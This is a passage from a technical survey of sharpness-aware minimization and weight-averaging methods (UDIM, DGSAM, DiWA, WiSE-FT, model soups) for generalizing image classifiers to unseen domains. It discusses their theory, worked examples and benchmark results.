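Unseen domains aren't available in training, so UDIM uses altered source images instead. It changes each image, within a fixed distance, in the direction that makes the disagreement largest. Shin and colleagues prove a bound without the separate distance term that limits the theorems for SAM and FAD. Their bound takes the maximum over all domains, including unseen ones. Distance still matters, because training only lowers the bound for domains that small changes to the source images can imitate, and turning a photograph into a sketch takes a large change.

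The UDIM paper reports that SAM and its variants do little to reduce the disagreement during training on PACS. It also reports that UDIM consistently beats these variants on several benchmarks, with the clearest gains when the training data contain little information about domains. But UDIM trains on altered images, which can help by itself, so its gains are weaker evidence for flatness than gains from FAD, which trains on the same images as ERM.

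### DGSAM: the sharpness of each domain

A minimum can look flat when the loss is averaged over the source domains and still be sharp for individual domains. Suppose a perturbation raises the loss on one domain by 0.4 and lowers it on another by 0.3. The mean loss rises by only (0.4 − 0.3)/2 = 0.05, so it looks almost flat in this direction, although the first domain is very sensitive to the perturbation. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) call these fake flat minima and designed DGSAM to avoid them.

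In an extreme case, one domain has the V-shaped loss |w − 0.1| and the other has |w + 0.1|. Between −0.1 and 0.1, moving w lowers one loss by as much as it raises the other, so the total loss, which is their mean, stays at 0.1. With ρ = 0.05, the total loss therefore has zero sharpness at w = 0, while each domain's loss has a sharpness of 0.05. Song and colleagues prove more generally that, of two minima, the one with lower sharpness in the total loss can have higher average sharpness across the individual domains. In their two-weight example, both SGD and SAM ended up in the fake flat minimum, even though a region that was flat for both domains existed.

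This problem is specific to worst-case sharpness, because each domain can have a different worst direction. Average-case sharpness is a mean over perturbations, so with equally weighted domains its value for the total loss is the average of its values for the individual domains. The V-shaped example also shows that a domain can be "sharp" without being curved, since both losses are straight lines with opposite slopes at w = 0. High sharpness in individual domains can thus mean that different weights are best for different domains, and a method that reduces it may help as much by improving agreement between domains as by increasing flatness.

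DGSAM, short for "decreased-overhead gradual SAM", replaces SAM's single climb with one climb per source domain. For S domains, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch from every domain and put the domains in random order.
2. Compute the first domain's gradient at w, and climb a distance ρ along it.
3. Compute the second domain's gradient at the new point, climb ρ along that, and continue in the same way through all S domains.
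4. At the final point, compute the first domain's gradient again, since its earlier gradient came from the unperturbed weights.
5. Return to w and step downhill using the sum of all S + 1 gradients, multiplied by S/(S + 1).

DGSAM reuses the gradients from the climb in the downhill step, which saves computation. SAM needs two gradients for each of the S source domains, or 2S in total. With the three source domains of PACS, DGSAM computes four domain gradients per step, SAM six and ERM three. However, DGSAM must compute its gradients one after another, because each depends on where the previous climbing step ended.

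On DomainNet, Song and colleagues found that repeatedly climbing along the total gradient, as SAM does, raised the loss steeply for some domains and barely changed it for others. Climbing along one domain's gradient at a time raised the losses much more evenly. These results agree with Zhang, Fan and colleagues' diagnosis that a few domains dominate SAM's perturbation. On PACS, plots of the loss around the trained weights showed that SAM had found a flat minimum for the total loss but not for the separate domains. DGSAM's minimum was flatter for all three source domains and for the total loss.

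In the DGSAM paper's DomainBed comparison, DGSAM had a higher average accuracy than earlier methods, and its results varied little between repeated runs. The figures for the earlier methods come from other papers, so the size of DGSAM's lead is uncertain. The sharpness measurements are more informative, since they show that DGSAM flattens the losses of individual domains as intended. But they don't separate the benefit of flatter domain losses from the benefit of treating the domains more equally, which DISAM does without measuring each domain's sharpness.

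### Corrupted images and calibration

SAM helps more reliably on corrupted images, such as those with noise, blur or fog. Aizawa and Hayashi (2025), in *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty*, trained three networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with SGD and with SAM, and tested them on 15 types of corruption. They used the same number of passes over the data for both, so SAM again took about twice the computation. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over three runs.

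| Training data | Network | Clean, SGD | Clean, SAM | Corrupted, SGD | Corrupted, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.3 | 95.9 | 74.1 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-2 | 94.9 | 95.3 | 73.6 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 76.4 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 48.5 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-2 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 45.1 | 46.8 |
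| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 51.8 | 53.9 |

SAM improved accuracy on corrupted images in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.1 points. It also improved accuracy on clean images every time, and removed a larger share of the errors on them. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, for example, SAM removed about 12% of the errors on clean images and 7% of those on corrupted ones. The gains carry over to corruptions, but they seem to come from a better network overall, and they don't support the conjecture that flatness matters more under distribution shift.

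SAM can also improve calibration, which is how closely a network's stated probabilities match how often it is right. In a well-calibrated network, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, especially when they overfit. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that a large network trained on CIFAR-100 with SGD was much more confident than accurate, while its confidence nearly matched its accuracy when trained with SAM.

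Their explanation starts from the probability p that the network gives to the correct label. SAM's climb lowers this probability. For a batch of one example, and if the loss does not bend downward too strongly along the climb, the probability p̃ at the perturbed weights satisfies

p̃ ≤ e^(−ρ‖g‖/2) · p

With p = 0.9, ρ = 0.05 and a gradient of length 2, p̃ is at most about 0.86. Tan and colleagues then show that SAM's loss on the example is at least

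ℓ − λH(p) + H(p̃), with λ = (1 − p̃)/(1 − p)

where ℓ is the ordinary loss and H is the entropy, which is highest for a probability of one half and zero for complete certainty. In the example, λ is at least 1.44. Since λ is always greater than 1, they interpret the expression as a reward for less certain predictions at the unperturbed weights. The reward becomes stronger late in training, when overconfidence is usually worst.

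Tan and colleagues report that SAM-trained networks also stay well calibrated on several types of corrupted images. Combining the predictions of several such networks improved calibration further, particularly on out-of-distribution data. CSAM, a variant they designed to improve calibration, had a lower calibration error than SAM. This benefit is different from the accuracy gains on DomainBed, because a network's confidence can become much better calibrated under a shift without any change in the classes it predicts.

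## DiWA: averaging independent runs, and the dispute over flatness

In 2022, Ramé and colleagues argued that weight averaging works so well on DomainBed's unseen domains because the averaged network behaves like a prediction ensemble, not because of flatness. In their view, an ensemble gains most when its members make different mistakes. SWAD averages networks from a single run, which tend to make similar mistakes, so their method, Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), averages networks from separate runs. It reached 68.0% on DomainBed, against 66.9% for SWAD, but most of that lead comes from a better starting point.

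### The method

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually fails, because very different weights can compute the same function. For example, if a network outputs the product of its two weights, then (3, 1/3) and (1/3, 3) both give 1, but their average, (1.67, 1.67), gives 2.78.

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights mostly avoid this problem. The loss tends to stay low along the straight line between two of them, a property known as linear mode connectivity, so their average is a good network too. DiWA relies on this property:

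1. Take an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, add a classifier layer, and start every run from these weights. The classifier's own starting weights are either random or come from linear probing, which trains the classifier first while the encoder stays fixed.
2. Fine-tune the network many times with different hyperparameters. From each run, keep the weights with the highest validation accuracy on the source domains.
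3. Average the networks. The uniform version averages all of them. The greedy version goes through them from the highest validation accuracy to the lowest and adds each one only if the average's validation accuracy does not fall.

Model soups, a similar method from the same year, uses the same two selection rules.

The hyperparameters have to stay within a mild range. Each run draws a learning rate of 1, 3 or 5 × 10⁻⁵, a dropout rate of 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶. The batch size is always 32. DomainBed's range is much wider, with learning rates up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The runs also differ in the order of their batches, in the random changes to the training images and in when they stop.

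DomainBed's protocol already trains 20 networks for every method and keeps only one. DiWA averages the weights of all 20, so it needs no extra training on the benchmark, and the averaged network runs as fast as a single one. Someone who would otherwise train only once would need 20 times as much compute for training.

### Why averaged weights act like an ensemble

Ramé and colleagues use the same kind of Taylor expansion as Arpit and colleagues did for the moving average. The first-order terms cancel again, so for M sets of weights w_m with average ŵ,

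(1/M) Σ f(w_m) = f(ŵ) + O(Δ²)

where the left side is the output of a prediction ensemble and Δ is the largest distance from any network to the average. The averaged network therefore gives nearly the same output as the ensemble if the networks are close together.

In the two-weight example, the weights (1.1, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9) give outputs of 1.21 and 0.81. The ensemble's output is their mean, 1.01, and the averaged weights (1, 1) give 1. If the two networks are five times as far from their average, at (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), the ensemble gives 1.25 and the averaged weights still give 1. The gap grows 25 times, from 0.01 to 0.25, as the squared term implies.

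Ramé and colleagues checked the approximation on OfficeHome by training on clipart, product images and photographs and testing on art. With two to nine networks, the averaged weights were slightly but consistently more accurate than the ensemble. The same happened on PACS. The expansion can't explain this lead, since it shows only that the two outputs are close. Ramé and colleagues leave the question open but point to a formula in which the gap depends partly on the curvature of the loss on the test data, so flatness may contribute to it.

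### Four sources of error

Because the averaged network resembles an ensemble, an older decomposition of ensemble error carries over to it. For squared error, the expected error on the target domain is

bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance + O(Δ̄²)

Bias is the difference between the correct answer for an image and the mean prediction over many repeated training runs. Variance measures how far a single run's prediction tends to be from that mean, and covariance measures how much two runs' predictions tend to deviate from it together. The last term, locality, is the error from replacing the ensemble with averaged weights, and it grows with the distance between the networks.

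Suppose the variance is 0.10 and DiWA averages 20 networks. If they are much alike, with a covariance of 0.09, the variance and covariance terms add up to

0.10/20 + (19/20) × 0.09 = 0.0905

which is hardly better than the 0.10 of a single network. With a covariance of 0.06, the sum is 0.062. Using 60 networks instead of 20 lowers this only to 0.0607, so beyond a certain point more networks help much less than more varied ones. Averaging does nothing about the bias. If the squared bias is 0.20, the total error falls from 0.30 to about 0.261 at best in these examples, and 0.20 of it would remain however many networks one averaged.

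Covariance can't exceed variance, so the average is at least as good as its typical member if the locality term is small. The gain is largest when the covariance is low. Networks from one run share hyperparameters, batch order and training noise, and differ mainly in how long they have trained, so their covariance is high.

The OfficeHome experiments support this reasoning. Networks from separate runs made more varied errors on the art images than networks from a single run. An average also gained more over its members when their errors varied more, and this effect was stronger in averages of more networks. The decomposition predicts this stronger effect because the factor (M − 1)/M increases from 0.5 for two networks to 0.89 for nine.

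In a more direct test, Ramé and colleagues took 60 networks from separate runs and 60 from one good run, ranked each group by validation accuracy, and averaged the weights of the best M in each. The two averages started out equally accurate and both improved as M grew, but the average of separate runs improved more.

### How different the runs can be

DiWA needs networks that make different errors but still have similar weights. The next table shows how lifting one of DiWA's two restrictions affects percentage accuracy on OfficeHome's art domain, both for DiWA and for a prediction ensemble of the same networks.

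| Classifier start | Hyperparameters | DiWA, 20 runs | Ensemble, 20 runs | DiWA, 60 runs | Ensemble, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | mild range | 67.3 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| Different in each run | mild range | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| Shared | extreme range | 56.6 | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.7 |

Starting each run with a different classifier makes the networks more diverse. With 20 runs, this raises the ensemble's accuracy by 1.4 points but lowers DiWA's by 2.3, because averaging the weights no longer works well. An extreme range of hyperparameters lowers both accuracies, since some settings produce poor networks, but DiWA falls much further, to 56.6%, well below the 62.9% of a single ERM network trained in the mild range.

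The most accurate combination in the table is an ensemble, at 68.5%. DiWA takes less compute to run, but it can use only the kinds of diversity that keep the weights close enough together to be averaged.

Varying the training objective produces one such kind. When the 20 runs mixed ERM, CORAL and a version of Mixup that blends images from different domains, accuracy on art rose from 67.3% to 68.4%. Some of that increase came from better individual runs, since averaging only Mixup runs gave 67.8% and averaging only CORAL runs gave 67.7%.

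### What averaging can do about each kind of shift

The decomposition also predicts when averaging should help. Suppose that, on source images, the mean prediction over many runs is almost exactly right. Ramé and colleagues show that the squared bias on the target domain then comes from two places:

bias² ≈ ∫ (f_T(x) − f_S(x))² p_T(x) dx + ∫ (f_T(x) − f̄_S(x))² p_T(x) dx

Here f_S and f_T are the correct labels in the source and target domains, f̄_S is the mean prediction, and p_T is the distribution of target images. The first integral runs over images that can occur in both domains. It is positive only if the correct labels differ between the domains, so it measures correlation shift. Averaging doesn't change the mean prediction, so it can't reduce this integral.

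The second integral is over target images that can't occur in the source domains. A network trained only on photographs may misclassify certain sketches in the same way in every run. This error is also bias, but it arises under a diversity shift. Averaging therefore can't remove all of the error, even when the labels stay the same.

Averaging can reduce the variance, and the next step is to show that variance grows with diversity shift. The proof needs two strong assumptions. The first is that the network is in the kernel regime, where it is so wide that it behaves like a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel K(x, x′), a measure of how similar two images are to the network. The second is that K(x, x) has the same value λ for every training image, while the similarity between any two different training images is close to zero. The variance on a target image x is then approximately

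var(x) = K(x, x) − (1/λ) Σ K(x, xᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the training images. Suppose λ and K(x, x) are both 1. A target image with a similarity of 0.9 to one training image and 0 to the rest has a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the highest similarity is only 0.3, the variance is 0.91. The training data say little about an unfamiliar image, so different runs can reach different answers.

Averaged over the target images, the variance equals

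(n/2λ) · MMD² + terms that depend only on the target images

where n is the number of training images and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between the two sets of images. As the target set moves further from the source set, the runs disagree more and averaging has more to gain.

This is a useful model of the mechanism, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is in a real network. A ResNet-50 is not infinitely wide, and photographs of dogs in a training set resemble one another. Ramé and colleagues outline how to handle groups of similar images but do not give a full proof. In the theory of very wide networks, the disagreement between runs also comes largely from random initial weights, which DiWA's runs share. The formula also does not show that variance outweighs bias under a diversity shift, so the experiments matter more here.

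### The test on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST tests the prediction about correlation shift. In its three domains, the colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Ramé and colleagues held out each domain in turn and selected networks using only data from the other two. The table gives percentage accuracy on the held-out domain.

| Method | 90% match | 80% match | 10% match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
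| ERM | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 | 51.7 |
| Moving average of one run | 68.9 | 71.8 | 10.0 | 50.3 |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 51.3 |
| DiWA, uniform, 20 runs | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 | 50.8 |
| DiWA, uniform, 60 runs | 69.3 | 72.3 | 10.3 | 50.6 |

No form of averaging beat ERM overall. In the domain where the colour cue reverses, every method was right only about 10% of the time, as expected from networks that classify by colour and ignore the digit. The prediction ensemble also failed, because all the runs had learned the same misleading rule. The ensemble doesn't average weights, so its failure can't simply be due to networks whose weights were too far apart to average.

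IRM and Fishr, two methods designed to find features that work in every source domain, also stayed at about 10% in the reversed domain. They reached 58.5% and 58.9% only when the experimenters used test-domain images to choose networks. ERM networks chosen the same way reached 21.5%. Uniform DiWA stayed at 10.6% because it averages every run instead of selecting among them.

The result is consistent with the ensemble explanation but is not evidence against the flatness explanation. The bound behind SWAD also assumes that the labels stay the same, so it does not guarantee a benefit under correlation shift either.

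### Results on DomainBed

The five main DomainBed datasets are a better test of whether averaging works under diversity shift. The table gives the average percentage accuracy for each way of initializing the classifier, all from runs by Ramé and colleagues.

| Method | Random start | Linear-probed start |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Moving average of one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
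| DiWA, greedy, up to 20 runs | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| DiWA, uniform, 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, uniform, 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |

SWAD's 66.9% comes from a random start. With the same kind of start, DiWA scores only 0.2 points more than SWAD with 60 runs and slightly less with 20. The paper has no result for SWAD with linear probing. The moving average, which closely resembles SWAD, gained 0.5 points from linear probing, so SWAD would probably gain something too.

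DiWA beats the moving average by 0.5 points with 20 runs and 0.9 points with 60 when both begin from the same linear-probed start. These are the fairest estimates of what separate runs add, and are much smaller than the 1.5 to 2 points that the moving average gains over ERM.

The 60-run version also benefits from training on more of the source images. It combines 20 runs from each of three random splits of these images into training and validation sets. Each run trains on 80% of the images, but fewer than 1% are in the validation set in all three splits, and so never used for training. The 60-run version has no error bars because combining all three repetitions leaves only one result.

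With a random start, DiWA's uniform average of 60 runs beat SWAD on PACS (89.0% against 88.1%), VLCS and OfficeHome, but was behind on TerraIncognita (49.0% against 50.0%) and slightly behind on DomainNet. Some bad runs lowered the average on those two datasets. Greedy selection filtered them out, raising accuracy on TerraIncognita from 48.9% to 50.5% with 20 runs. With linear probing instead of a random start, selection made little difference on TerraIncognita, where the uniform average reached 51.4% and the greedy one 51.6%.

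A few runs give most of the benefit. With linear probing, uniform DiWA reached 67.1% using five runs. The experiments took about 20,000 GPU hours in total, mostly for the 2,640 training runs behind the main results.

### The evidence against flatness

The average of separate runs may be flatter than its members, so its higher accuracy doesn't by itself contradict the flatness explanation. Ramé and colleagues therefore compared flatness and accuracy directly. They trained networks on three OfficeHome domains, tested them on the Art domain, and measured the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the curvatures) on the source domains and the target.

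SAM lowered the trace about as much as the moving average did, but it was less accurate. Applying the moving average to a SAM run gave the flattest solution, but it was less accurate than the moving average of an ordinary run. Combining SAM with DiWA had a similar effect on art, as the following accuracies show.

| Combination | ERM runs | SAM runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 62.9 | 63.5 |
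| DiWA, greedy, up to 20 runs | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| DiWA, uniform, 20 runs | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| DiWA, uniform, 60 runs | 67.7 | 67.4 |

SAM may have helped a single network slightly, although the difference is within the margin of error. It made every averaged network worse, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. If averaging worked by making the solution flatter, we would expect more flatness to help, or at least not to hurt.

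Cha and colleagues had already seen this with SWAD. Across DomainBed, SWAD scored 66.9% with ordinary training and 65.5% with SAM.

| Dataset | SAM | SWAD | SWAD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.8 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| VLCS | 79.4 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| OfficeHome | 69.6 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 43.3 | 50.0 | 45.3 |
| DomainNet | 44.3 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Average | 64.5 | 66.9 | 65.5 |

Two thirds of the 1.4-point drop comes from TerraIncognita, where SAM does badly even without averaging. On the other four datasets, adding SAM lowers SWAD's accuracy by 0.6 points on average. Cha and colleagues also used SAM's default settings for the combination, without tuning them. The results give no sign that SAM and averaging reinforce each other on these datasets, but they are weaker evidence of a conflict than the overall drop suggests.

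Cha and colleagues suspected that SAM keeps the weights from varying much during training, which leaves less diversity for SWAD to average. Ramé and colleagues later found that, on art images, the errors of checkpoints from a SAM run were indeed more alike than those of checkpoints from an ordinary run.

Lower diversity explains why averaging helps SAM less, but not why the final network is less accurate. Suppose ordinary networks have a variance of 0.10 and a covariance of 0.06, while SAM networks have a variance of 0.07 and the same covariance. Averaging 20 networks reduces the combined error from variance and covariance by 0.038 for ordinary networks and by only about 0.01 for SAM networks. But the SAM average still has a slightly lower error, at 0.0605 against 0.062. For the SAM average to be worse, SAM must also increase the bias, the covariance or the locality error, and the diversity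 measurements don't show whether it does.

### Why the two flatness measurements disagree

Cha and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about which method is flatter. On PACS, randomly perturbing the weights raised the loss least for SWAD, more for SWA and still more for SAM. If this is the right way to measure flatness, the averaged networks are both flatter and more accurate than SAM's, and flatness could still explain their higher accuracy. The case against that explanation depends on measuring flatness by the Hessian trace.

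The conflict is surprising because the two measures are closely related. At a minimum, a random perturbation of small length r raises the loss on average by r²/(2d) times the trace of the Hessian, where d is the number of weights. Both measures should therefore rank networks of the same size in the same order. The results may differ because the studies used different datasets and averaging methods, or because the perturbations were too large for the formula to hold.

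Which of two minima is flatter can depend on how far from the minimum the loss is measured. For example, with a single weight w, the loss w² has a curvature of 2 at its minimum and the loss 0.5w² + 100w⁴ has a curvature of 1, so the second is flatter by the Hessian. The second loss is also lower at a distance of 0.05, at about 0.0019 against 0.0025, but at a distance of 0.2 it is higher, at 0.18 against 0.04.

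There is some evidence that SAM's solutions are like this. In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) compared SAM and SWA on in-distribution tasks, measuring flatness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. They also averaged the weights along SAM runs. The table gives the median eigenvalue over training batches for an image classifier and for a network that summarizes computer code.

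| Task | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| Summaries of Python code | 16.7 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

By this measure, SAM is flatter than SWA on both tasks. But when Kaddour and colleagues plotted the loss along the line from each solution towards the ordinarily trained network, they found a steep rise next to SAM's solution. The loss a tenth of the way along the line was about twice as high as at the same distance in the opposite direction. For SWA, the two losses were about equal. Averaging the SAM weights moved the image classifier away from the steep rise and into a flatter region.

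This could reconcile the two measurements, since SAM would score better if only the curvature of the floor were measured, and averaging would score better if the measurement extended to the walls. It also fits the plots from the Lookahead experiments, in which SAM's solution was at the edge of the low-loss region on the unseen domain. A direct test would compare the trace with the rise in loss at several distances, using the same networks on the same unseen domains.

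The code task also includes a case where averaging helped without flattening the sharpest direction. SWA raised the F1 score, a measure of how well the predicted words match the correct ones, by 0.83 points from 15.73, but left the largest eigenvalue, which measures curvature in that direction, unchanged. Other directions may have become flatter. SAM lowered the largest eigenvalue by a third and gained 0.57 points.

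Flatness still matters under the ensemble explanation. DiWA works only if the loss stays low between the networks it averages, which is a kind of flatness over longer distances and only in certain directions. A broad low-loss region may be what allows the weights to be averaged, while the gain in accuracy comes from combining different predictions. A prediction ensemble gets a similar gain without needing such a region.

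### SAM and averaging on other tasks

Combining SWA and SAM looks better on in-distribution data. Kaddour and colleagues tested the combination on 42 tasks involving images, language and graphs. On CIFAR-100, the image classifier gained 1.6 points from SWA, 1.8 from SAM and 2.2 from both. They report that the combination beat the worse of the two methods in 39 of the 42 tasks, but beat both in only slightly under half. Its main advantage was reliability, because SWA and SAM tended to fail on different tasks and the combination usually kept the benefit of whichever one worked.

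Ramé and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the distribution shift. Variance is larger on unfamiliar data, so losing diversity should do more harm there. This is plausible, but the studies also differ in their networks and training, and Kaddour and colleagues left out domain generalization.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later studied the same trade-off in prediction ensembles in *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff*. They trained ensembles of three ResNet-18s with SAM at various perturbation sizes and tested them on corrupted images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. As adaptive worst-case sharpness fell, the individual networks became more accurate on the corrupted images, but their errors became more alike, so ensembling removed a smaller share of those errors. The trade-off was steeper for narrow networks and for networks with many of their weights removed. They still conclude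 that lower sharpness benefits the ensemble as a whole, which differs from the results for averaged weights on DomainBed.

They also derive the trade-off for a linear model with random data and a quadratic loss. For a single weight with curvature h and learning rate η, each step of ordinary training multiplies the distance to the solution by 1 − ηh. The version of SAM in this analysis multiplies it by 1 − ηh(1 + ρh). With η = 0.1, h = 1 and ρ = 0.5, these factors are 0.9 and 0.85. After ten steps, ordinary training leaves about 12% of the initial variance between runs and SAM leaves about 4%.

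SAM reduces diversity here because every run reaches the same solution sooner. But a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so SAM can reduce sharpness only by shrinking the remaining slope. Five or six more steps of ordinary training would have the same effect. The runs also start from different random weights, while DiWA's runs share a starting point. The experiments are therefore better evidence of a trade-off in real networks than the theorem is.

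To keep the networks more diverse, Lu and colleagues propose SharpBalance, which applies SAM to a different part of the training data for each network. It scores each image's effect on a network by the squared length of the loss gradient. Each network then uses SAM on the images that score highest for the other networks and ordinary training on the rest. This improved the ensembles on both clean and corrupted images, with a larger lead at higher levels of corruption, and training took about 1% longer than using SAM throughout. SharpBalance combines the networks' predictions, so these results don't show whether averaging their weights would also benefit.

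Xu (2023) combined SAM with averaging weights from separate runs in a master's thesis, *Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Few-Shot Domain Adaptation*. On CIFAR-100, an average of ten networks scored 84.3% with SAM and 84.1% with Adam, a difference too small to mean much without error bars.

The gains were larger when the averaged network was then trained on ten labeled images per class from the target domain. Xu tested this on shifts between collections of digits, such as from handwritten digits to house numbers. SAM beat Adam in 13 of 14 comparisons, by up to nine points. With a pretrained ResNet-18, accuracy on house numbers rose from 65.2% to 70.7%. But these networks were trained on labeled target data, which domain generalization rules out. Xu also reports no comparison of SAM and Adam without averaging, so SAM may just have produced better individual networks.

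The thesis also describes a direct attempt to increase diversity by training networks in pairs and penalizing similar gradients within each pair. An average of 40 such networks scored 88.5% on PACS, compared with 89.0% for DiWA with 60 runs. On VLCS, an average of 30 scored 77.9%, compared with 78.6% for DiWA. The smaller number of networks is unlikely to explain the difference, since Xu found that accuracy hardly improved beyond 20. The penalty can also make each network less accurate or push their weights too far apart, so greater diversity does not guarantee a better average.

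## Averaging models fine-tuned from CLIP

DiWA starts from networks pretrained on ImageNet. In 2021 and 2022, another group applied weight averaging to CLIP, which was pretrained on much broader data. CLIP already classifies many kinds of images well before fine-tuning, so its original weights can also be useful in an average. Averaging raised accuracy on shifted images by several points, but there is little evidence that flatness explains the gain. Much of it seems to come from staying near the pretrained weights, and some of the rest from combining different predictions.

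### How fine-tuning erodes robustness

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned web images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled examples of the classes.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP better at ImageNet but often worse on related images. The usual tests are five datasets with ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set collected in the same way as the original, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Because the images change but the classes don't, these are mostly diversity shifts. The test images are out-of-distribution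 only relative to the fine-tuning data, since CLIP's pretraining data may include similar images.

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on the five shifted sets fell from 73.3% to 68.6%. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet-A, by 12 points, but rose by 6 points on ImageNet-V2.

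The damage is also hard to detect from ImageNet accuracy. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies on shifted images up to 8 points apart.

### Interpolating with the original weights

The remedy in the same paper, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes CLIP as usual and then mixes the result with the original weights:

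w_α = (1 − α) · w₀ + α · w₁

Here w₀ is the original CLIP, w₁ is the fine-tuned network, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Trying another α requires no new training. The table gives percentage accuracy for the large CLIP model.

| α | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original CLIP) | 76.6 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
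| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |

The network halfway between the two (α = 0.5) is more accurate than either, both on ImageNet and on the shifted images. On the shifted images, it gains 8.3 points over the fine-tuned network and 3.6 over the original. The choice of α isn't critical, since the best value for the shifted images, 0.35, scores only half a point more than 0.5. On six other shifts, involving satellite images, wildlife cameras, video frames and new versions of CIFAR-10, the halfway network gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points over the fine-tuned one.

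### Model soups

A year later, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged many fine-tuned networks with one another. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model 72 times on ImageNet with random hyperparameters, then averaged the resulting networks into soups using the uniform and greedy rules that DiWA also uses. For the greedy rule, they used held-out ImageNet images as the validation set.

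| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Single network with the best ImageNet accuracy | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup (5 networks) | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Prediction ensemble | 81.2 | 50.8 |
| Greedy prediction ensemble | 81.9 | 49.4 |

The uniform soup beats the single network that did best on ImageNet by 3.6 points on shifted images. Part of this gap comes from the choice of comparison network. Among 70 of these networks, the one that did best on shifted images reached 50.7%, less than a point below the uniform soup. But finding that network requires shifted images, while making the soup does not.

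The gains were smaller with a much larger network pretrained on about three billion images. The greedy soup combined 14 of the 58 fine-tuned versions and reached 90.9% on ImageNet and 85.0% on the shifted sets. The version with the best validation accuracy reached 90.7% and 84.4%.

### When the weights can be averaged

Like DiWA, soups rely on fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights, which tends to keep the networks in one low-error region. Wortsman and colleagues plotted the error in a plane through the original CLIP and two fine-tuned versions. The plot showed a single basin on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, with none of the three networks at the bottom.

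This pattern breaks when one of the two versions is trained with a learning rate ten times higher, because the error then rises along the path between them. The greedy rule leaves such networks out, because they are also less accurate on their own. A uniform soup includes them. In 20 tests on text classification, where learning rates went up to 0.001, the uniform soup never beat the best single network. On one task that compares pairs of sentences, it lowered the accuracy of a large language model from 82.7% to 50.2%. The greedy soup beat the best single network in 10 of the 20 tests and matched it in the rest.

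For two networks, Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for the difference in loss between averaging weights and averaging predictions:

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ ½ α(1 − α) · [β²V − L″]

V measures how much the two networks' outputs differ on classes to which the soup assigns substantial probability, and β rescales the outputs so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy. L″ is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the networks. With α = 0.5, β²V = 0.4 and L″ = 0.8, the soup's loss is 0.05 lower than the ensemble's. If the loss is flat along that line, so that L″ = 0, the soup's loss is 0.05 higher.

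Curvature therefore helps the soup in this comparison. When the loss curves upward between the networks, they sit on opposite walls of a bowl and their average lies nearer the floor, which is how Izmailov and colleagues explained SWA. A low-loss basin makes averaging possible, but less curvature between the networks does not make averaging more useful. The formula predicted the measured differences well for 21 pairs of networks, except at the highest learning rate.

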